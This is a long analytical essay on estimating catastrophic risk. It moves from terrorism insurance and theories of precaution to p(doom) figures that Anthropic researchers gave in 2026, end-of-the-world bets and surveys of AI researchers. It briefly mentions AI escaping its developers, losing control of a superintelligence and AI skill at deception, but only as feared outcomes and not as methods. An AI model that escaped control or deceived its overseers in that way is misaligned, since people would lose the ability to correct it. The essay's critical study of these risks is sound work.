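Terrorists, unlike hurricanes, also respond to what other people do, which means that few patterns in past attacks can be trusted to last. If guards make one tower safer, attackers may choose another. If the police look for people of a certain type, a terrorist group can send someone who doesn't fit. Gordon Woo, an analyst at the modelling firm Risk Management Solutions, warned in 2002 that some attackers would have no long history with radical groups and might be committed to the cause one month and not the next.

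Insurers can still do business on this basis. Ericson and Doyle found that a company may accept a risk despite scientific uncertainty if it can absorb the possible loss. Bougen described how reinsurers pass catastrophe risks on to investors. In a catastrophe bond, investors put up money and earn a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of the money if the catastrophe happens. Aradau and van Munster concluded that speculation on financial markets has replaced the calculation of frequency and severity.

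Because a market can produce a price without much knowledge of the odds, the price is poor evidence about them. If an insurer charges $3 million to cover the tower, an outsider who sees only the premium can't tell whether the insurer believes the 1 in 135 figure or believes the odds are 1 in 500 and has added over $2 million for uncertainty.

Some official work does not estimate how likely an attack is. Each year the Treasury presents insurers with an imaginary attack, set in Newark in 2025 and in Ashburn in 2026, and works out what each group of insurers would pay. These loss figures are enough to test whether insurers could meet their obligations. Estimating the probabilities is still a research project. In 2024 the Treasury and the National Science Foundation invited universities to set up a center that would help insurers estimate terrorism and catastrophic cyber risk "with greater certainty".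 Two proposed centers were still in the planning phase in June 2026, more than twenty years after the industry was supposed to have the problem under control.

### Precaution: when ignorance becomes a reason to act

Insurance compensates for losses after an attack. Governments also wanted to prevent the next attack, and Aradau and van Munster, building on Ewald's account of precaution, argue that the lack of knowledge changed how governments approached prevention.

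On that account, which Beck also relied on, precaution replaces insurance where the harm may be serious and irreversible and scientists can't tell how likely it is. The idea entered German environmental law in the 1970s. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

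Ewald thought precaution changed what counts as a reason. He compared it with Descartes' demon, an all-powerful deceiver who might be behind even the most obvious beliefs. Descartes used the demon to find out which beliefs could survive any doubt. An official who follows Ewald's precaution imagines that some innocent-looking activity hides the worst possible outcome, and so has to take seriously doubtful hypotheses, mere suspicions and even the predictions of prophets. The drawback, for Ewald, is that a society that reasons this way stops valuing enterprise and innovation.

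Aradau and van Munster find the same reasoning in the "war on terror". They identify four elements: no level of risk is acceptable, policy starts from the worst case, the harm would be irreversible, and suspects have to prove they are harmless. Britain held foreign terrorism suspects without trial in Belmarsh prison. According to a newspaper report that Aradau and van Munster cite, the evidence against some detainees included a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. Surveillance spread to whole populations because nobody could say in advance who was dangerous; an official account of the London bombings of July 2005 called the four bombers "unexceptional".

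The British prime minister, Tony Blair, set out the reasoning in a speech in March 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq. He conceded that intelligence is not hard fact, then asked whether people would rather he acted and turned out to be wrong, or failed to act and hoped for the best. Blair treated a gap in the evidence, which would once have counted against going to war, as part of the case for it.

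This is good evidence of how officials justified their decisions but weaker evidence of why they made them, since a government may go to war for the sake of an alliance and cite precaution afterwards. Precaution also did not replace the older techniques of profiling and insurance, which Aradau and van Munster themselves say continued alongside it.

O'Malley doubts that precaution usually works as Ewald describes. The European Commission defined it in 2000 as a "reasoned and structured framework of action", and in practice it has often led to more research and public debate. O'Malley cites Michel Callon and two colleagues, who argue that officials must consider the worst case along with every other hypothesis, but needn't base the decision on it. The term "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration supports this milder reading.

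Another problem with Ewald's stronger version is that a worst case gives no guidance on what to do. The commission that investigated the 2001 attacks blamed a failure of imagination and recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" the use of imagination. O'Malley replies that officials had imagined so many attacks that some were bound to resemble the one that happened. No government can prepare for every attack that officials imagine, so in practice it asks experts which are more likely. Any scenario it drops could then turn out to be the next failure of imagination.

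Acting to prevent a danger has worst cases too, as in Beck's comparison of nuclear power with climate change. The invasion of Iraq went ahead because of weapons that turned out not to exist, and the war killed more than 100,000 people. So officials who follow precaution in the strong sense still have to judge how likely each danger is. But they no longer have to state their estimates, which are therefore harder to criticise than a modeller's 1 in 135.

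### What Dean's argument proves

Terrorism insurance supports part of the Foucauldian reply. Insurers called the danger uninsurable, but within about a year modellers had estimated its odds, Congress had set a deductible and companies were selling policies. If modellers can put odds on a terrorist attack by asking a panel of experts, they can do the same for any danger they can describe. Beck's claim that some dangers cannot be calculated is therefore false if it means that nobody can produce a number for them.

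Dean draws a stronger conclusion, that it makes no sense to call a risk incalculable. This follows from the premises, but only because the second premise defines risk as calculable. Beck could give up the word "risk" and say that there are dangers for which nobody has a well-founded estimate. That claim is consistent, and Dean's premises give no reason to think it false. The definition is also very broad. Aradau and van Munster credit Dean with showing that people often make risks "calculable" through qualitative knowledge that nobody can quantify. If even a hunch counts as a calculation, it is trivially true that nothing is incalculable.

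Beck needs a way to distinguish good numbers from bad ones, and insurance provides one. A life insurer, like the insurer of 10,000 separate houses, sees thousands of cases a year. If its mortality table is badly wrong, it will soon find out and can raise its premiums.

A terrorism modeller is closer to the observer of the wooden town. No attack has been large enough to trigger federal payments in the 24 years since Congress passed the Act. The chance of that was 79% if the yearly odds of such an attack were 1 in 100 and 62% if they were 1 in 50, so the quiet years hardly help to decide between the two. They are strong evidence against yearly odds that stayed at 1 in 5, because the chance of 24 quiet years would then have been about 0.5%. But governments spent those years trying to prevent attacks, so the odds may have been 1 in 5 at the start and fallen later.

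Both the life insurer and the modeller have made a danger calculable in Dean's sense. They differ in how soon anyone would discover an error in the number, and in how large the error would have to be before anyone noticed. This difference also limits what O'Malley's best example can show. Fire insurers could do without actuarial tables because fires came every year, which let them correct their guesses. Their success with informal judgement is weak evidence that it would work in a trade where the next correction may be decades away.

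A Foucauldian might answer that standards for a well-founded number have a history, and that the aim is to study that history. Dean does describe the task as investigating different modes of calculation, which is a legitimate task. But a history of standards doesn't show that all numbers meet them equally well. O'Malley calls the experts' likelihoods guesswork and the damage estimates reasonable approximations, and so ranks two sets of numbers in the same model by how well founded they are.

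O'Malley's objection to the "crude binary" still holds, and it is the strongest part of the reply. Many estimates rest on less evidence than a life table but more than a pure guess, and Beck's two ages of risk leave little room for them.

### Beck as realist and constructivist

The remaining disagreement is about whether dangers exist before anyone treats them as risks. "I am both a realist and constructivist," Beck wrote in 2000, and he called the choice between the two pragmatic. He held that the dangers are real and that culture and politics determine which of them a society worries about.

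Aradau and van Munster reply that Beck brings in social construction too late. In his account, technology first produces a real risk, and society only then decides how to respond. They think this leaves out dangers such as street crime and migration, which become risks through the techniques people use to record and manage them. Migration also doesn't fit Beck's picture of authorities who pretend to control the uncontrollable, since authorities often describe it as out of control.

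This is a fair complaint about the range of Beck's theory, but it is less convincing as an objection to his realism. In August 2001, American insurers were covering the World Trade Center against terrorism without treating terrorism as a separate risk. They had no models of it, and their policies often didn't mention it. About a year later, it had its own exclusions, models and Act of Congress. Ewald's premise describes that change well. But the towers were already in danger that August, before anyone in the insurance business had made the danger into a risk, and the insurers still owed the money after the attack.

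## Individual estimates: the Anthropic researchers' statements of September 2026

The best-known estimate of the probability of extinction from AI comes from a post on X that a researcher wrote in reply to a colleague who had just resigned.

### The resignation and the reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the ...", but he gave no probability.

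Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies are under, but did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers see the danger and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied the same evening that Coxon was correct. In the post, quoted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), he put his personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human intentions and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He thought existing models posed a low risk. He did not explain how future systems might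 attack humanity, according to a BBC report reprinted by Nairobi Law Monthly.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" within a few years, and that senior employees tend to worry more. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported all three posts and called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

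Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Two days later, Forlini (2026) put the count at over 150 million views and complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley Escalates Warnings About Existential Risks of AI*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and the singer Sheryl Crow were among those who responded. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards includes the resignation under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

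Many readers suspected the statements were marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Coxon answered in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had quit two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence that Hubinger, who stayed, was sincere, or that either of them is right.

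Within two days people were running the two statements together. The headline of Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attached Hubinger's figure to Coxon's name and Coxon's deadline. But Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away, and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. If the danger were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030:

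$$1 - 0.9^{0.43} \approx 4.4\%$$

Hubinger may expect most of the danger to come earlier or later than that, but he doesn't say so in his post. Reports also tended to drop the "greater than" sign, even though someone whose estimate is 11% and someone whose estimate is 60% could both write ">10%".

### Where the term came from, and who else has given a number

Mathematicians write P(rain) for the probability of rain, and "p(doom)" began as a half-joking use of that notation among people who discussed AI risk online, notably on the forum LessWrong. It is unclear who used it first. By December 2023 it was common enough for the *New York Times* to call it a "morbid new statistic". Shendruk (2026) quotes that phrase in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and denies that p(doom) is a statistic.

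Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and Scribner collected several estimates from well-known people. The table sets them beside Hubinger's.

| Who | Estimate | Date | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
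| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10% to 20% | August 2026 | Human extinction | None |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | About 20% | Unclear | "Doom" | None |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | Unclear | "Doom" | None |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | 2026 | "Doom" | None |

Only Hubinger's estimate comes with a date, an outcome and a deadline. Without these, it is hard to tell how much the others disagree. The low end of Hinton's range, 10%, is odds of 1 to 9, while Yampolskiy's 99.99% is odds of 9,999 to 1, about 90,000 times higher. Yet one person could consistently hold both views if the 10% referred to extinction in the next ten years and the 99.99% to extinction eventually. LeCun's comparison ranks two dangers, but readers can't turn it into a number without knowing how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is.

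An estimate can depend as much on how the outcome is defined as on who makes it. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in the week of Coxon's resignation, published several estimates together. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of the first powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that same period at 46%. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* advises caution because the estimates it gathers vary in their conditions, time horizons and definitions.

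Three of the figures in the table, all between 10% and 25%, are probably not independent, so their closeness is weaker confirmation than it might look. When Musk gave a range of 10% to 20% at a conference in March 2024, he said he probably agreed with Hinton. Hinton said in the same year that his own view was above 50% and that he quoted a lower figure out of respect for people who were less worried. Keynes expected much the same of people who distrust their own judgement. Averaging such estimates, as a terrorism modeller would, counts some opinions twice.

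On CNN, Hinton called estimates of AI existential risk wild guesses and said that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling". LeCun also thinks any figure is a wild guess, though he disagrees with Hinton about the danger. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, an employee of an AI safety organisation wrote that they had held a p(doom) of 5% to 15% "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", without believing that the more extreme scenarios were likely to happen.

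### What a stated number commits a speaker to

A percentage based on a gut feeling still limits what other estimates a person can consistently hold. Anyone who gives extinction from AI a 10% chance within ten years must give it at least a 10% chance within twenty. They must also give at least a 10% chance that a broader catastrophe that includes extinction will happen within those ten years, and that AI capable of killing everyone will exist by the end of them.

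The number also has to be consistent with the speaker's beliefs about the steps that lead to catastrophe. To use made-up figures, a speaker might believe there is a 50% chance that companies build a superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that they lose control of it if they build it, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if they lose control.

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.10$$

Someone who takes the lack of a plan more seriously, and doubles the chance of losing control to 80%, has to accept an overall estimate of 20%. Two people who both say 10% may have different reasons, with one expecting superintelligence soon but trusting the engineers, and the other expecting it later but trusting them less. Hubinger's post didn't break down its estimate this way.

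A probability estimate doesn't determine how the person who gives it should act. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, describes readers who concluded that the researchers couldn't be sincere, because a sincere believer would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. This overlooks what an action would change. A researcher may believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and also believe that the chance would be higher without safety researchers at the leading companies, which is a reason to stay. Coxon, who shared the fear, decided it was not a good enough reason. Coxon and the researchers who stay disagree about how much one employee or one company can affect the outcome, and neither side gave a number for that effect.

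### A bet on the end of the world

The dollar ticket that gives meaning to other subjective probabilities is worthless for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this in January 2017 with a bet in which the optimist paid first.

Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI whose goals conflict with humanity's has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Because Caplan paid in advance, Yudkowsky can spend the money before any such catastrophe.

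Let $p$ be the probability that AI ends the world before the deadline, and $r$ the yearly interest rate after inflation. Over the 13 years of the bet, the $100 would otherwise grow to $100(1+r)^{13}$. The average repayment is $200(1-p)$. The bet is fair when the two are equal:

$$100(1+r)^{13} = 200(1-p)$$

If $r$ is zero, the break-even probability $p$ is 50%. If $r$ is 2% a year, the $100 grows to about $129 and $p$ falls to about 35%. Yudkowsky should want the bet if his own probability is above $p$, and Caplan should if his is below.

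At about 5.5% a year, the $100 grows to $200 and the break-even probability is zero. A person who would otherwise have to borrow at a higher real rate should take Yudkowsky's side even if certain that the world will survive, because the bet would be a cheaper loan. So the bet on its own doesn't show that Yudkowsky put the probability of doom by 2030 above 50%, or even above 35%. To infer his probability from the bet, outsiders would need to know what else he could have done with the money.

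The definition of an ended world is also narrow. Under the terms in Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the world has ended only if no biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". If AI seized permanent control and left some people alive, that would be an existential catastrophe, but Yudkowsky would still owe the money. Caplan later made a second bet, paying Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500 if the world had not ended by the same deadline. Because Colburn had less time to earn interest before repaying, the break-even probability at any positive interest rate was closer to 50% than in the first bet.

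Both bets are badly suited to testing a figure like Hubinger's. Someone who gave doom a 10% chance by 2030 should have been on Caplan's side in 2017, since the average repayment would have been $180, well above $129. For someone who believes the chance is 10%, a fair ten-year bet, again at 2% interest, is $100 now against about $135 later, compared with $122 for someone who believes the chance is zero. An interest rate of about 3% instead of 2% would make up the whole difference, so a bet at these odds can't show whether two people disagree about a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone or only about interest rates.

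### The case that the number borrows authority

Several writers argued in the following weeks that researchers should stop publishing such figures. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that it rests on the speaker's reputation because there are no past cases to count, as there are for rain or fatal plane crashes. Shendruk cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters have no special knowledge of this subject. Shendruk also does not expect combining many experts' guesses to improve the estimates.

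In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complains that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume that it is an expert's estimate based on evidence. Gold accepts that private probabilities can help technical people compare and revise their beliefs, but wants researchers to warn the public without citing probabilities.

Gold also objects that Hubinger left college only in 2019. This is the weakest part of the argument, because if nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, twenty more years in the industry would not have given Hubinger one.

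In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what a sensible estimate would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock taught forecasters to define an outcome, set a deadline and wait, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the outcome is everyone's death. Harford prefers a project Tetlock is involved in, which has AI models forecast smaller disasters too. Hinton had recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

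Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. Planners at a mainframe computer company once carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not consider what kind of machine would supply it, and the demand went to laptops and game consoles. A correct p(doom) would likewise leave open whether the danger comes from an engineered virus or from an AI that escapes its developers, and governments would prepare differently for each.

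### What a vaguer warning would have hidden

The usual defence of numerical estimates is that verbal ones are worse, because people can agree on a phrase like "a serious chance" while disagreeing about the probability. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

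In the week of Coxon's resignation, Christiano wrote of "a meaningful risk" that humans lose control of AI "in the very near term". Readers can't tell from this whether Christiano was more or less worried than Hubinger. Coxon's and Marks's "could" is even vaguer, since it fits a probability of 50% as well as one of 0.1%.

Hubinger's statement, by contrast, was clear enough to disagree with outright. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, put the chance of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing", though he took AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats seriously. He might well have accepted that AI "could" kill everyone in some remote sense. But he credited Hubinger for the phrase "kill all humans", which defines the outcome and does not give a number. Most of the estimates in the table lack such a definition, so they can hide disagreement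 about as well as Kent's phrase did.

Gold is right about how people interpreted the figure. Axios explained that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, and asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving the same odds for the next generation of aircraft. A head of aircraft safety would have test results and accident records, but Hubinger had neither. Listeners who took the 10% as an estimate based on such data trusted it more than the evidence justified.

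It is less clear that leaving out the number would have helped. Coxon warned without one, as Gold recommends, and Coxon's posts had over 100 million views at about the time the BBC counted 10 million for Hubinger's. News reports then spread the 10% figure much further than the post itself, so the comparison understates the figure's effect, but the alarm and anger plainly did not depend on it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport treats the researchers' statements as an admission that they are building a weapon of mass destruction, and quotes Marks, who gave no number, alongside Hubinger. In each case, the statement's authority came mainly from the speaker's job.

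A percentage is easier to challenge than "could", and Hubinger's 10% would have been easier still to challenge if he had published his reasons, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors. Lambert doubts that AI will improve itself as fast as researchers at the leading companies expect, and Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent at all. Either objection might lower Hubinger's estimate a lot or very little, depending on how he arrived at it.

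## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

Asking many researchers the same question can show whether Hubinger's 10% is an unusual estimate. The best-known survey of this kind is by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 of them. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similar within 100 years was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%.

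Three other surveys are more recent. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers an open-ended question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked specialists about catastrophic harm by 2030. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, asked attendees for their estimates beforehand.

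| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI papers, 655 of them on this question | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| University College London, summer 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | The one thing about AI that worries them most | About 3% named existential risk |
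| MIT FutureTech and University of Queensland, September to November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from each of 24 AI risks | Mean of 21.5% for the highest risk |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and by January 2026 it had not posted them on its blog. The 2023 answers are therefore still the usual point of comparison, although they are old for such a fast-changing field.

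### How the wording changed the answer

Only 655 people answered the 100-year question because AI Impacts had three versions and gave each respondent one of them at random.

| What causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
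| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from losing control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the respondents who got the narrower question gave higher estimates on average. No respondent saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. A likely explanation is that the narrower question describes a specific scenario, which people often find more believable than the general category it belongs to.

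Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The mean should have been higher than in the other versions, because the question assumes very capable AI and "extremely bad" includes extinction. Perhaps people give less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five. The journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that another team gave a similar group of researchers the same five outcomes in 2019 and found a median of 2% for the worst.

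The way a question is asked can have much larger effects. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

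Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replied to this and other criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She argues that a respondent whose real guess was one in a million but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1% and would be unlikely to choose 5%. She adds that only one study has found the effect. Respondents who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines have probably come across other small probabilities, yet their median answer is 9%, somewhat higher than that of other respondents.

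This is a good answer to the suggestion that 5% is a clumsy way to write "almost zero". It is a weaker answer to the graduates' results, because they may have had no settled belief for either format to reveal, in which case neither number was their "real" estimate.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Suppose eleven researchers give these estimates:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 80%

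The median is the middle answer, the sixth, which is 5%. The mean is the total divided by the number of people:

$$\frac{158}{11} \approx 14.4\%$$

These invented answers have the same median and mean as the real answers to the 100-year question. The 80% answer makes up half the total. If it were 20% instead, the mean would drop to 8.9% and the median would not change.

The median better describes a typical researcher's view, while the mean suits someone who has to act on the answers without knowing whom to believe. An official who thought each of the eleven respondents equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, 14.4%, because a 1 in 11 chance that the most worried person is right adds a lot to the overall probability. The cube-root method for combining three estimates of a truck bomb would be useless here, even if extended to eleven people, because a single answer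 of 0% makes the product zero.

Rounding makes the median less informative than it looks. People tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median is usually one of them and can jump from one to the next. If one of the two people at 5% had said 10%, the median of the eleven would have doubled, while the mean would have risen by less than half a point. In the survey, Grace and colleagues report that 47% of respondents gave at least 10% when asked about AI advances in general, and 51% did when asked about losing control. That small difference moved the median from 5% to 10%, so the means are a better measure of how much the wording mattered.

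A median on a round number can also stay the same even when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in both years.

### Who answers, and who gets asked

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey. When Grace (2024) summarised the results for an online forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and that they would have given different answers.

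The median could be lower if non-respondents held slightly different views from respondents. About 58% of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for the whole group would be below 5%. It would be close to zero only if non-respondents' views were very different from respondents'.

There is some evidence that respondents were not unusually worried about AI. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid participants $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, which gave unworried researchers a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people left when they saw questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that the median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all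 about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have joined out of concern.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation to take the survey. She suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply. She seems to have been right, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to respond. But senior and junior researchers gave similar answers, so the difference in response rates probably had little effect on the result.

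Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The choice of whom to invite can affect a survey's results far more than who replies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) uses an adapted version of the AI Impacts question and reports that the audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. Small changes to the question and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already.

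The Summit survey also has selection bias. People who think the danger is negligible rarely become leaders in existential risk, and the published results cover only those who agreed to share their answers. One critic guessed that the circle the organisers invited represents about 30% of thinking on the subject. The lowest estimate among the 59 respondents was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

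Even in this group, the answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Some of the spread comes from the question, which doesn't mention AI and leaves "disempowerment" undefined. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. So it would be wrong to report the 25% as safety leaders' estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

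*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts in its survey who were least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned. This gives some support to the idea that the gap between the two groups exists because safety specialists know more. But people who are already worried may also be more likely to study the arguments, and a survey that asks everyone only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

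### What counts as a catastrophe

The 21.5% that Scribner charted in an article on p(doom) comes from the study by Saeri and colleagues. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, experts assessed the risks in their own fields by dividing 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The 21.5% is the mean for catastrophic harm from "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, if nobody introduces new safeguards. The mean fell to 12% with practical, cost-effective safeguards.

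Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a "one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. But the catastrophic level also includes financial losses of more than $100 billion and lasting damage to democracy or other institutions. An AI accident as expensive as Fukushima would qualify even if it killed nobody. An expert could put 20% on catastrophe because of the risk of a ruinous cyberattack, yet think extinction almost impossible.

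The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching this level. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

This would be a bad inference, and Saeri and colleagues warn against it. The risks are probably correlated, and some overlap. If an AI system helped someone build a biological weapon, the result could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". On the same figures, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the chance of the most likely risk.

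The way these experts were selected also somewhat favored people worried about AI risk. Some volunteered through a public form, and each rated only the dangers they work on, which they may take more seriously than other people do.

### What researchers mention when nobody prompts them

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He thought that merely asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The University College London team avoided this by letting respondents describe in their own words what worried them most. About 3% named existential risk.

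*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by team member Karanam, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not." That goes further than the result allows. The team asked for only one worry, and someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may well worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities. 86% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any of the other ten problems they were asked about. The two surveys are compatible if many researchers consider extinction possible but few think of it first.

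That gives some support to Dietterich, because a researcher who seldom thinks about extinction may have made up the 5% figure on the spot to answer a survey question.

The London survey also has weaknesses. AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, puts the survey's response rate at 4%. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the researchers responded before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Opinions may have changed since.

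### Measuring opinion and measuring the danger

These surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI takes existential risk seriously. More than 1,500 published researchers told AI Impacts that an outcome as bad as extinction had at least a 5% chance, and that count would stand even if every researcher who did not respond thinks the risk is zero. Researchers also do not agree that disaster is likely, since 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more probable than bad ones. Surveys are good at establishing how opinion varies within a group.

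Surveys are much better at measuring what researchers believe about an AI catastrophe than at establishing its probability. The 14.4% mean has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, and ten times as many respondents would cut it to about 0.3, but this describes the uncertainty about what researchers believe. Surveying another 10,000 researchers would add more opinions about a single event that hasn't happened.

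Averaging many guesses can produce an accurate estimate when the guessers know something relevant and their mistakes are independent, because the high guesses then cancel out the low ones. AI researchers do know something relevant, but they read the same papers and headlines, and surveying more of them won't cancel out the mistakes they share. Question wording can also cause shared mistakes. Everyone who got the question about losing control saw the same words, so any bias the words introduced remains in the average.

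AI Impacts also did not ask respondents to justify their estimates, so outsiders cannot check an answer of 5% for mistakes the way Rasmussen's critics checked his fault trees. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Saeri and colleagues made their survey easier to check by collecting written reasons and publishing their data, although reasons for worrying about an outcome fall far short of a calculation of its probability.

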